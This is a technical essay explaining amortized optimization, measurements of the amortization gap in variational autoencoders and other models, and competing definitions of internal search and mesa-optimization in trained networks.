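# Networks Trained to Predict Solutions: When They Search Internally and How They Fail Outside Their Training Distribution

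## Predicting a solution and computing one

Amortized optimization uses a neural network to solve many similar problems. Engineers train the network in advance on many problems from one family, after which it outputs an answer to a new problem in a single quick calculation. They use it to steer robots, choose chess moves, route delivery vans and design molecules. In direct optimization, the older approach, a program starts work when the problem arrives. It proposes candidate solutions, scores them, and revises them until time runs out or the scores stop improving.

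It is usually easy to tell from the outside whether a system predicts solutions or computes them, but it is harder to tell what a network does internally. A large network performs many steps of calculation between its input and its output, and nothing in the training procedure prevents those steps from amounting to a search. When does this happen, and does a network that searches fail differently on unfamiliar problems from one that has only learned which answers tend to go with which inputs?

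### A family of problems

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets up the subject with three symbols. A description x specifies the particular problem, y stands for a candidate solution, and a function f(y; x), the objective, measures how bad y is as an answer to x. The solution is the y that makes f smallest:

y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

For a walking robot, x lists the current angles and speeds of the joints, y lists the torques to apply, and f is the cost of moving that way. In Amos's humanoid example, x has 45 numbers and y has 17, and a new problem comes up at every moment of the walk. In statistical inference, which has the same form, x is an observation, y describes a probability distribution over its hidden causes, and f measures how badly that distribution fits.

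A toy family makes the contrast easy to follow. Let f(y; x) = (y² − x)², which reaches its lowest value, zero, when y is a square root of x. A direct method such as gradient descent computes the gradient of f, its slope at the current candidate, and moves the candidate a little way downhill, again and again:

new y = old y − α × (gradient of f at old y)

Here α is the step size. With x = 4, a starting guess of 1 and α = 0.05, the first five candidates are 1, 1.6, 2.06, 1.96 and 2.02, and later ones converge to 2. The whole computation has to be repeated for x = 5.

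An amortized solver is a function ŷ(x) with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Training adjusts θ, usually also by gradient descent, until the outputs are good on average over the training distribution p(x), which describes what kinds of problems appear in training and how often. Running the trained network once from input to output, called a forward pass, takes the same amount of arithmetic whether the problem is easy or hard.

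Distribution shift is a difference between the problems used in training and the ones that come later. An example is giving the square-root network the number 10,000 after training it on numbers from 1 to 100. Gradient descent may need a smaller step size for this input, but it can still check its candidates against f, while the network can rely only on the parameters it learned in training.

### Two ways to train the network

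Training needs a loss, a number that says how bad the network's outputs are. If solved examples exist, the loss can be the average squared distance between the network's answer and the known one:

E‖ŷ(x) − y*(x)‖²

where E means the average over p(x). This is regression. It requires somebody to have solved the training problems already, and that can be a large job. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a project that trained networks to imitate the chess engine Stockfish, the training set held 15 billion evaluations of moves, which would have taken a single Stockfish process about 8,864 days to produce.

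The alternative is to put the network's answer into the objective and train on the result:

E f(ŷ(x); x)

Training with this loss takes no solved examples, but it requires f and usually the gradient of f, which is needed to backpropagate from the network's answer to its parameters.

The square-root family shows two problems with regression. Both 2 and −2 are solutions for x = 4. If the solved examples contain the two signs equally often, the output with the smallest average squared distance is 0, which is not a square root of 4. Either root minimizes the objective loss. Regression also ignores how much an error raises f. The answers 1 and 3 are equally far from 2, but f is 9 at 1 and 25 at 3.

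Training on the objective can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes f worse although a better answer exists further away. Amos therefore recommends regression for training a faster model to reproduce known solutions, provided they are unique and practical to compute, or when evaluating f takes a lot of compute. The objective loss suits a smooth f with few bad local minima. If f can be evaluated but has no usable gradient, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and reward, can replace training on the objective loss.

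Amos also points out that training with the objective loss is close to direct optimization. If a network ignores x and just outputs its parameters, and the training distribution contains a single problem, then each step of training is a step of gradient descent on that problem. Amortization applies the same kind of update to parameters that all the problems share, so what the network learns on one problem can help or hurt on another.

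### Whether the solver consults the objective at run time

Amos calls a model fully amortized if, once trained, it maps x to an answer without using f. A semi-amortized model uses f at run time, typically in a loop. One common design learns a starting guess, then takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the new problem. Another replaces the gradient step with a learned update rule, a small network that takes the current gradient and outputs the next step.

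Training a semi-amortized model usually means differentiating through the whole loop, so that the starting guess is good for the steps that follow it. This takes more compute because it involves second derivatives of f. Warm-starting takes less compute. It trains a network by itself to predict solutions, then passes its output to an ordinary solver, so the network gets no training signal from the solver's steps.

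A network can also learn the objective instead of the solution. In *EnerGNN* (Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou, 2026), an exact solver then minimizes the learned objective under hard constraints whenever a problem arrives. On a supply-chain problem for cell therapies, its answers came within 0.05% of the reference cost on average, 17.4 times faster than the full direct solve. But the solver's guarantee covers only the learned objective, so if the network ranks the wrong plan as best, the solver will return that plan.

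"Amortization" is now a broad term. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both learned optimizers and in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its input. The paper sorts these systems by what training produces: a procedure that turns a task's data into parameters for a fixed model, a predictor that reads the data directly, or both.

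The question of internal search is mainly interesting for fully amortized models. In a semi-amortized model, the engineers wrote the optimization loop and supplied f, so we already know where the optimization happens. A fully amortized network cannot call f, so if it compares candidates, it must use a criterion encoded in its parameters. Training does not guarantee that this criterion equals f.

### When training pays for itself

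Once trained, a network can predict a solution much faster than an optimizer can compute one. Amos timed the network inside a variational autoencoder, a model that learns compressed descriptions of images. It handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while gradient-based optimization from scratch took 8 seconds to reach answers of the same quality. Based on these rounded times, the network is 20,000 times faster (Amos gives 25,000). The comparison doesn't include the time spent training the network.

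Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $1,000 including any solved examples, that a prediction costs 1 cent, and that a direct solve costs 11 cents. Each prediction saves 10 cents, so the network has paid for itself after 10,000 problems. In general:

break-even number = training cost ÷ (cost per direct solve − cost per prediction)

| Problems solved | Total cost with the network | Total cost solving directly |
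|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,010 | $110 |
| 10,000 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $11,000 |

The break-even point depends heavily on how efficient the direct solver is. If speeding up the solver cuts the cost per solve to 2 cents, the network breaks even after 100,000 problems instead of 10,000, and at 1 cent it never does.

*An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (Afifi, 2026) applies the same formula to electricity, but treats the threshold as infinite if the network's answers are worse than the direct solver's by more than a chosen tolerance. The test case was planning routes to 50 customers for delivery vehicles with limited capacity. Training took about 105 watt-hours and each prediction used roughly 1/440 of the energy of a direct solve, so the network's total energy use, including training, matched the direct solver's after about 4,600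 problems.

That figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to about 700 if the direct solver runs for 120 seconds on each problem and rises to about 56,000 if it runs for one second. The fair setting is the shortest run that still finds routes as good as the network's, since running longer without finding better routes only makes the network look more efficient by comparison. The 105 watt-hours also cover only one successful training run. Afifi estimates that failed runs and tuning multiply the training energy by 10 to 100 in research settings, and the threshold grows in proportion. The formula also assumes that the problems keep coming from the same distribution. If they drift far enough to require retraining, the training energy must be counted again.

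Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou's method took 18.1 hours to prepare and made up that time after solving about 125 knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit). On auction problems it never made up its preparation time, because the ordinary solver was already faster. In drug design, the scarce resource is often the simulation that scores a molecule. The method in *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses about 50,000 scorings in training and none on a new starting molecule, whereas a search method needs new scorings for every molecule it is asked to improve.

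### From amortized inference to a classification of AI systems

Amortizing a cost in accounting means spreading it over time. The term entered machine learning through statistical inference. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, observed that people and robots face many similar inference problems, so they can do some of the shared computation in advance. Their method learned to guess hidden causes from observations, then passed the guesses to a sampling algorithm that could reject bad ones. Guessing many variables at once made the sampler faster than the standard method after enough training, but slower with little training because it rejected so many guesses.

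A year later, Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, contrasted amortized inference with "memoryless" algorithms, which treat every query as if it were the first. They asked 146 people to judge which officers in a military hierarchy had taken bribes. When an easier question came before a harder one that contained it, people's answers to the two questions were modestly correlated (0.28). The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed, which suggests that the participants were reusing earlier work.

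In 2022 Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, used this contrast to classify AI systems. Millidge calls a system a direct optimizer if it computes its response to each new situation on the fly, as a program does when it searches a tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns a function from inputs to successful solutions and applies it to new inputs. By these definitions, nearly all current machine learning is amortized. Millidge's definition of amortized optimization is slightly narrower than Amos's because, as worded, it assumes a dataset of solutions, which the objective loss does not require.

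Millidge expected direct and amortized optimizers to differ in safety, with amortized ones staying closer to their past behaviour. Part of the reasoning is that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best possible solution, while an amortized one would find only the best guess its data support. That limit assumes a fixed dataset, but a system that produces its own training examples can use extra computing power to make better ones.

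Game engines are the standard example of combining prediction with computation. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the network takes in a position and outputs a policy (a probability for each move) and a value (an estimate of the result), and that the search calls the network repeatedly as it explores continuations. During training, the program plays itself using the search, and gradient descent trains the network to predict the moves played and the results reached. The network thereby amortizes the search, and the next round of search starts from better guesses.

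Researchers have also removed explicit search during play. The largest networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* still reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. According to *Stop Regressing* (2024), AlphaZero was substantially stronger on chess puzzles with 400 search simulations per move than with none, but changing the training loss was enough for a network without search to match the version with search on those puzzles.

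More recently, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined BT4, a network from the open-source Leela project. BT4 plays at grandmaster level on its policy output alone. Without its tree search, it is an amortized system by Millidge's definition. But each position passes through fifteen layers of calculation before the network outputs a move, and those layers might look ahead even when no search program runs around the network.

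## The amortization gap, measured in variational autoencoders

A network's predicted solution is often somewhat worse than the one an optimizer would find. The standard measure of this difference, the amortization gap, comes from research on variational autoencoders. With these models, researchers can optimize the answer to each problem directly and measure how far the network's answer falls short.

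### The model and its lower bound

A variational autoencoder (VAE) models how data such as images could arise. It first draws a latent variable z, a short list of unobserved numbers, from a simple distribution p(z) called the prior. A neural network called the decoder then turns z into a probability distribution over images, p(x | z). For handwritten digits, z might contain 50 numbers that jointly determine which digit appears, how it slants and how thick the strokes are, while the image x has 784 pixels.

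Training adjusts the decoder so that real images become probable under the model. Many values of z could have produced a given image, so its probability adds up the contributions of all of them:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

When the decoder is a neural network, this integral is intractable. It also gets in the way of inference, which here means working out which values of z probably produced an image. By Bayes' rule the exact answer, the true posterior, is

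p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x)

and the denominator is the same integral.

The VAE therefore has a second network, the encoder, which takes x and outputs an approximate posterior q(z | x). This is usually a factorized Gaussian, with a separate bell curve for each number in z and no correlations between them. For 50 latent numbers, the encoder outputs 50 means and 50 variances. The encoder is an amortized solver because it uses the same parameters to solve a separate inference problem for each image.

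Both networks train on the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, written L[q]. To derive it, start from the fact that log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z | x) for every z, where p(x, z) = p(x | z) p(z). Adding and subtracting log q(z | x), then averaging over values of z drawn from q, gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)] + E_q[log q(z | x) − log p(z | x)]

The first average is L[q]. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q, the encoder's answer, from the true posterior, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. L[q] therefore never exceeds log p(x), and the difference between them equals this divergence. Estimating L[q] requires only the prior, the decoder and samples from q, so gradient steps can raise it even though log p(x) itself can't feasibly be computed. In the earlier notation for optimization problems, −L[q] is the objective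 f.

### Two sources of error

The encoder's answer can fall short for two reasons. No factorized Gaussian matches a posterior with two separate peaks, whatever its means and variances. And where some Gaussian would fit well, the encoder may output a different one. To separate these errors, let q* be the best distribution of the allowed form for one particular x, meaning the one with the highest L. Adding and subtracting L[q*] splits the shortfall:

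log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains even with the best answer of the allowed form. The second is the amortization gap, the additional loss from using the encoder's output instead of that best answer. Neither gap can be negative. They are measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

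In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured both gaps on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 3-bit CIFAR (CIFAR-10 photographs with each pixel's three colour channels either on or off).

L[q] comes straight from the encoder's output. To find q*, they optimized a separate Gaussian for each image, starting from the prior instead of the encoder's output. They adjusted its means and variances with Adam, a standard gradient method. Every 100 steps they averaged the recent values of the bound, and they stopped after ten averages in a row were no better than the best so far. This takes a lot of compute, so they used 1,000 images from each of the first two collections and 100 from CIFAR.

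Cremer and colleagues estimated log p(x) in two ways. The first draws many values of z from the encoder's distribution, weights each by p(x, z)/q(z | x), and takes the logarithm of the average weight. The second, annealed importance sampling, moves samples gradually from the prior to the true posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions. Both give lower bounds on log p(x), so they kept the larger value. As a check, they also computed an upper bound on images simulated from the model. The upper and lower bounds agreed to within 0.1 nats for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and within 1 nat for CIFAR.

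The results for the factorized Gaussian, in nats per image, were:

| Images | log p(x) | L[q*] | L[q] | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −89.80 | −91.23 | −92.57 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −97.47 | −100.53 | −104.75 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | −816.9 | −831.65 | −869.12 | 14.75 | 37.47 |

In the CIFAR row, the bound given by the best Gaussian for each image is 831.65 − 816.9 = 14.75 nats below log p(x), and the bound given by the encoder's Gaussian is a further 869.12 − 831.65 = 37.47 nats lower. Amortization accounts for 72% of the total gap of 52.22 nats. A VAE can also compress images, and −L[q] is then roughly the length of the compressed image. That length is about 1,254 bits per image with the encoder's Gaussians and about 1,200 with the individually optimized ones.

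If the search for q* sometimes stopped early, the true amortization gap is larger than the table shows. The CIFAR figures also come from only 100 images.

The encoder was trained on all of these images many times, so the gap exists even without distribution shift or new images. It arises because the encoder uses the same parameters for tens of thousands of inference problems, and the parameters that work best on average are not the best for each image.

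A larger encoder reduces the amortization gap. When Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units, the gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. They also fixed a decoder trained on MNIST and paired it with a new encoder that had no hidden layers. With that encoder, the approximation gap was 1.91 nats and the amortization gap was 43.22 nats.

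Allowing distributions more complicated than Gaussians has a less predictable effect. On CIFAR, a flexible family that bends Gaussians into other shapes cut the approximation gap to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap rose slightly, to 42.12. With the MNIST encoder that had no hidden layers, flexible distributions cut the amortization gap from 43.22 to about 13 nats. The transformations that bend the distribution have their own parameters, which partly make up for the encoder's small size.

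### The decoder adapts to the encoder

The approximation gaps in the table are small partly because the decoder and encoder train together. If the encoder can output only factorized Gaussians, training favours a decoder whose true posteriors are close to factorized Gaussians.

Cremer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by fitting Gaussians to two trained models. The best Gaussian fell 1.43 nats short of log p(x) for the model trained with a Gaussian encoder, and 24.60 nats short for the model trained with the flexible family. The images were the same, so the difference lies in what the decoders had learned. Larger decoders adapt more easily. The approximation gap fell from 3.90 nats for a decoder with no hidden layers to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four.

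This adaptation has a drawback that neither gap measures, because both compare the encoder with its own decoder. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) gives a toy example in which a Gaussian encoder restricts the decoder to a mostly linear function of z, even though fitting the data requires a more complicated one.

A smaller gap can therefore accompany a worse model. Cremer and colleagues normally trained their VAEs with a schedule that phases in one term of the bound. Without the schedule, the total gap on Fashion-MNIST fell from 7.28 to 4.34 nats, but log p(x) also fell, from −97.47 to −102.56. The encoder came closer to the best answer for its decoder, but the decoder described the images less well.

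### New images from the same distribution

An encoder can also overfit, fitting its training images better than new ones of the same kind. Cremer and colleagues tracked the gaps on Fashion-MNIST during training. The approximation gap was about the same for training and held-out images, but the amortization gap was larger for the held-out ones.

Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, isolated the encoder's share of overfitting. They trained a VAE on black-and-white MNIST images for 1,000 passes through the data. As training went on, the model's score improved on the training images and worsened on the test images. They then froze the decoder at various stages and retrained the encoder on the test images, which removes the encoder's overfitting but not the decoder's. With the retrained encoders, the test score hardly worsened as training went on, so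 most of the overfitting was in the encoder.

Retraining on test images is a diagnostic, since in practice the test images are not available in advance. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues used the decoder to generate extra inference problems. They drew values of z, decoded them into images, and trained the encoder on an equal mixture of real and generated images. (Scientists who amortize inference for simulators also train on generated examples.) The decoder stayed fixed, so any improvement came from the encoder. The scores are in bits per dimension, the compressed length divided by the number of pixel values, and lower is better:

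| Test images | Ordinary encoder | Encoder trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white MNIST | 0.200 | 0.187 |
| Greyscale MNIST | 1.543 | 1.513 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.592 | 4.572 |

The improvement is about 10 bits per image for black-and-white MNIST, or 6.5% of the compressed length. For CIFAR-10 it is about 61 bits per image, but only 0.4% of the compressed length, because full-colour photographs take far more bits to encode.

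Overfitting complicates the advice to use a larger encoder. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, Cremer and colleagues compared a larger encoder with a smaller one that output flexible distributions. By the end of training, the two models had similar log p(x) on held-out images, but the larger encoder's L[q] was significantly lower. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) instead recommends limiting the encoder's capacity and accepting a larger gap in training to keep the encoder and decoder from overfitting.

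### Images from a different distribution

More recent experiments test encoders on data unlike their training data. In *Brain-like Variational Inference*, Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024) built a VAE with no encoder. It finds q for each image by taking up to 1,000 gradient-based steps on the bound. They compared it with an amortized VAE of the same type and with hybrids that combine an encoder with several steps of refinement. They trained all the models only on MNIST digits.

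On digits rotated by up to 180 degrees, the model without an encoder still produced good reconstructions, while the amortized model's were substantially worse. The model without an encoder also had the lowest error on letters and on characters from other alphabets. On small photographs, its reconstructions kept improving with more steps, while the hybrids levelled off or diverged. The amortized model did better on another measure. A simple classifier using its latent variables recognized rotated digits about as accurately as upright ones.

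The encoder's contribution to this is hard to determine because each model learned its own decoder. Without an encoder, the decoder learned short, edge-like strokes, which can combine into almost any picture. The amortized model's decoder learned shapes resembling whole digits or large pieces of them. The models also differed before any shift. In versions with simpler decoders, the mean squared error on ordinary MNIST digits was 0.0044 without an encoder and 0.0255 with one.

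Work on sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models, separates the encoder from the decoder better. The decoder is a dictionary with one direction for each concept, and the encoder predicts which few concepts are active in the language model's internal state. The alternative to the encoder, sparse coding, runs an optimization for every input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the encoder as faster but somewhat less precise.

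*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on new combinations of familiar concepts. The smallest example has three concepts, with at most two active at once, and the system receives only two measurements. The training data paired concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data paired concept 1 with concept 3.

The standard sparse autoencoder failed on the new pair. Adding a layer of 256 units to its encoder made its answers nearly perfect on the training pairs, almost eliminating the gap there. But on the new pair, the autoencoder still wrongly assigned every test point to one of the training pairs. Sparse coding recovered all three pairs.

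In larger experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept a trained dictionary fixed and replaced only the encoder with direct optimization. With 5,000 concepts, two common types of sparse autoencoder scored about 0.25 on a scale where 1 means perfect recovery of the concepts. Direct optimization scored about 0.4 at its best setting with the same dictionary, and about 0.95 with the true dictionary. The encoder caused some of the loss, but the faulty dictionary caused most. In a comparison of whole systems, both losses would have looked like effects of amortized inference.

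### Which gaps can be closed

An encoder always gives the same output for the same input. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, worked out when this alone prevents an encoder from matching direct optimization. It does not in a VAE, because each image has its own latent variable and identical images have identical best answers, so an ideal encoder exists. The gaps that Cremer and colleagues measured must therefore come from encoders that were too limited or imperfectly trained. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates these two causes, using "amortization gap" for the part of the gap that no setting of the encoder's parameters could close and "optimization gap" for the rest.

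In a hidden Markov model, by contrast, each hidden state depends on the previous one, so the same observation can call for different answers at different places in the sequence. Margossian and Blei show that no shared function of the observation can match direct optimization in general, and that giving the function more of the sequence as input does not solve the problem.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) shows how to trace such errors to particular design choices. It compares Gaussian processes with neural processes, both mathematically and in small experiments. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a curve from a set of observed points and estimates the uncertainty at every location. The exact calculation takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of observed points. A neural process is a network that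 learns to output similar predictions in time proportional to n.

One error arises because the network converts each observed point into a list of features and averages the lists, so different sets of points can have the same average. Young gives an example with one feature, √2 cos(πx), where x is the location of a point between 0 and 1. The two feature values cancel for points at 0.10 and 0.90, and also for points at 0.45 and 0.55, so the average is zero for both pairs. But the exact posterior variance is 0.30 for the first pair, which is informative, and 0.94 for the second. The rest of the network receives the same input in both cases, so training cannot make its answer right for both.

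The fix is to average the products of features, either in addition to the features themselves or instead of them. The squares do not cancel, so the network can tell the pairs apart. In theory, this makes the amortization gap shrink like 1/n² instead of 1/n. In Young's experiment with three features, the gap fell from 0.0082 to 0.0016 at 50 points and from 0.0014 to 0.000028 at 500 points.

Another error persists however many points the network is given. In a Gaussian process with known settings, uncertainty depends on where the observations are, not on their values. A standard neural process combines locations and values into one summary, so its predicted uncertainty changes even when only the values change. Young drew new values at fixed locations and measured how much a trained network's predicted variance changed. The part due to measurement noise shrank from 0.015 with 5 points to 0.0008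 with 1,000, but the part due to the underlying curve stayed at about 0.21.

The error is permanent within that architecture. A separate branch that computes uncertainty from the locations alone would remove it, but only if the data come from one known Gaussian process. If the network has to handle several kinds of curve, the values help identify which kind a given curve is, so a branch that ignores them could do worse.

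### What a small gap says about search

The amortization gap measures how much higher the loss is with a network's outputs than with the best answers of the same form, for a particular decoder and set of inputs. Engineers can monitor it on new inputs to detect when the encoder's answers get worse. They can also reduce it by refining those answers with further gradient steps, as *Iterative Amortized Hierarchical VAE* (Penninga and van Sloun, 2026) does for blurred and noisy images. But two networks with the same outputs have the same gap, even if one compares candidate answers internally and the other applies a fixed formula.

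In Margossian and Blei's simplest example, the amortization gap is exactly zero and the encoder does no search. Each observation x is a hidden number z multiplied by a constant τ, plus an offset shared by all the observations, plus noise with variance σ². The prior for z is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The best Gaussian for each z has a mean that is a linear function of x, with slope τ/(σ² + τ²), and a variance that is the same for every observation. An encoder therefore needs three learned numbers, a slope, an intercept and a variance, to match direct optimization on a dataset of any size.

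Testing an encoder on unfamiliar inputs also doesn't settle whether it searches internally. If the offset is known, the same linear function gives the exact posterior mean for every x, including values thousands of times larger than any in training. An encoder that learned this function would have no amortization gap on any input, even though it only multiplies and adds.

A large gap does not rule out search either. A network could compare candidates internally and still return a poor answer because it has too few layers to finish or because its criterion differs from L.

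## What makes a trained solver an internal optimizer

Two networks with the same outputs have the same amortization gap, so a definition of internal search has to refer to how a network computes its outputs. Most discussions start from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented in the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition because it searches over a network's parameters. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta") or, more plainly, an internal optimizer.

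The word "internally" excludes things that do a job well without optimizing anything themselves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no algorithm. A designer did the optimizing earlier, by looking through possible caps for one that worked. Hubinger and colleagues treat most image classifiers the same way. Training reduces their error, but the finished network generally performs no optimization of its own.

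The candidates can be outputs, plans, strategies or almost anything else. For the square-root problem, the obvious candidates are numbers, but a network could also compare intervals that might contain the root. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at Conjecture, gives the example of chess, where the candidates might be threats that every good plan has to answer, rather than moves.

The last part of the definition requires an explicitly represented objective. This internal objective is distinct from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from the system's actions. Everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, since one can always define an objective that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else. An internal objective exists only if the system uses it to rank candidates. After training, the internal objective, which no programmer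 wrote, determines an internal optimizer's outputs.

Hubinger and colleagues don't say what makes a representation explicit, and they acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition. Their main worry is powerful optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but add in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

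### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019) argued in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only one of two things people call optimization. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on its quality and tries again, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path, and each course correction affects both the outcome and the corrections still available.

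The two also differ in how easily an outsider can measure them. A program that picks the best of 1,024 candidates has done ten bits of optimization, because it takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 to one, and anyone can inspect the candidates and their scores. The missile's alternatives are flights that never happened, so the analyst has to decide which of them to count.

Demski is not sure how real missiles work, but one could contain a simple model of the target's motion and an explicit objective, yet calculate its steering from a formula. Because it would not search, Hubinger and colleagues would not call it an optimizer. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) similarly describes a rocket that keeps checking whether it is on track and adjusts, without calculating how bad a miss in each direction would be. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well on a single attempt,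 but it chooses every move by selection.

Demski notes that selection turns into control as the resources needed to evaluate a candidate grow to infinity, because the system must then commit to an option without feedback. A fully amortized network cannot evaluate its training objective f, so it also commits without feedback from f. It is therefore a controller with respect to f, with one attempt per problem, even if it internally selects among candidates by some other criterion.

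### Having a plan and searching for one

Work on game-playing networks also needs to distinguish representing a plan from searching for one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. It says a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's internal state and editing that state changes the plan accordingly. It defines search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value.

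A navigation system that retrieves a stored route has a causally represented plan, because an engineer can read the route and change where the vehicle goes by editing it. But the system hasn't compared that route with any others. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in their Sokoban network, but no mechanism that compares the values of alternative plans.

### Hard cases

The definitions agree about some solvers and disagree about others:

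| Solver | Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Selection (Demski) | Search (Taufeeque and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | No |
| Closed-form formula | No | No | No |
| Gradient steps built into layers | Yes | Yes | No |
| One candidate improved by a learned rule | If the rule uses a represented objective | If the rule gets feedback on the candidate | If it compares the old and new versions |
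| Heuristics that act as if they had a goal | No | No, but possibly control | No |

Hubinger and colleagues say that a lookup table, which stores an answer for every input, will never be a mesa-optimizer, however much optimization went into filling it. A closed-form formula, such as the linear function that solves Margossian and Blei's example, can handle inputs that no table contains, but it still produces only one answer, without comparing it to alternatives. Whoever derived the formula used the objective, but the network only needs to evaluate the formula.

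The built-in gradient steps are harder to classify. Suppose that each of five layers applies the update

new y = y + 0.2 × y × (x − y²)

which is the earlier gradient step for square roots with α = 0.05. Engineers do build networks like this, a practice called deep unfolding. According to *Deep Unfolding* (2025), a review of the field, designs that learn only settings such as the step size remain completely interpretable, because every calculation matches a known step of the original algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues count a planning network with built-in gradient descent as performing optimization, though its designers put the optimization there and training did not discover it. Demski also places gradient descent on the selection side, despite its imperfect feedback.

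Computing gradient steps in the layers is not search by Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, because the network holds only one candidate at a time and never ranks it against another. This matters when a step makes the candidate worse. For x = 100 and a starting guess of 1, the next two candidates are 20.8 and about −1,363, while f rises from 9,801 to about 110,600 and then to more than a trillion. The layers compute each gradient step but never f itself, so they pass the worse candidate on. A version that kept a new candidate only when it lowered f would have stayed at 1, a bad answer but the best it had found.

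Whether a solver with a learned update rule is an internal optimizer depends on what the rule learned to do. The rule might measure how far the current candidate is from solving the problem and correct the candidate accordingly, which is close to gradient descent. Or it might fill in details in a fixed order, without any measure of quality. Both kinds of rule can converge steadily on an answer, so convergence doesn't show which one the network learned. As *Searching for Search* points out, an image classifier also narrows a huge range of inputs to a single label, layer by layer, and this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about.

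*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) tries to write a definition that covers every kind of search. It lists ten possible substeps, including generating, evaluating, modifying and eliminating options, and shows that some are interchangeable. For example, merging two options has the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other. The resulting definition is too broad to help researchers decide what to look for in a network, so the essay recommends looking for individual substeps instead.

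An internal optimizer is a trained network that compares or improves candidate solutions by some criterion it represents. This includes a network that has learned to take gradient steps on a single candidate. Search is narrower, since it requires the network to evaluate each of several full or partial candidates and choose among them.

### Three places for an optimizer

An optimizer can run inside a single forward pass, where its candidate solutions would exist only as activations. The number of layers limits how much it can search but does not rule search out. For instance, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs transformers that look further ahead when they have more layers.

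A language model does not search merely by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), though the decoding program may then take the most probable one. A reader of *Searching for Searching for Search* suggested that this counts as search, but the network outputs the whole list of probabilities and can calculate it without comparing any candidates internally.

An optimizer can also extend over many forward passes. A language model that reasons in writing feeds each token it produces into the next pass, so it can write down ten options, rate them and choose one, even if no single pass searches. The text makes the candidates visible, but the model may not use everything it writes.

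In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They ran a tournament among 27 language models from around 2025 and kept the 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves and replies it mentioned. Chen and colleagues then fitted formulas that predict the chosen move from the tree. One formula carried values back from the deepest positions, assuming best play by both sides. A "myopic" formula scored only the positions right after each candidate first move.

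The myopic formula predicted the moves better than the full-tree formula for every model tested. On turns where the two disagreed, only the myopic formula was right 1,236 times, and only the full-tree formula was right 512 times. Deleting selected paragraphs of reasoning also indicated that the choice depended mostly on the shallow part of the tree. The trees did matter, since formulas that used them predicted moves better than one that ignored them. So the written reasoning appears to contain a real comparison of first moves, along with deeper look-ahead that has little influence on the choice.

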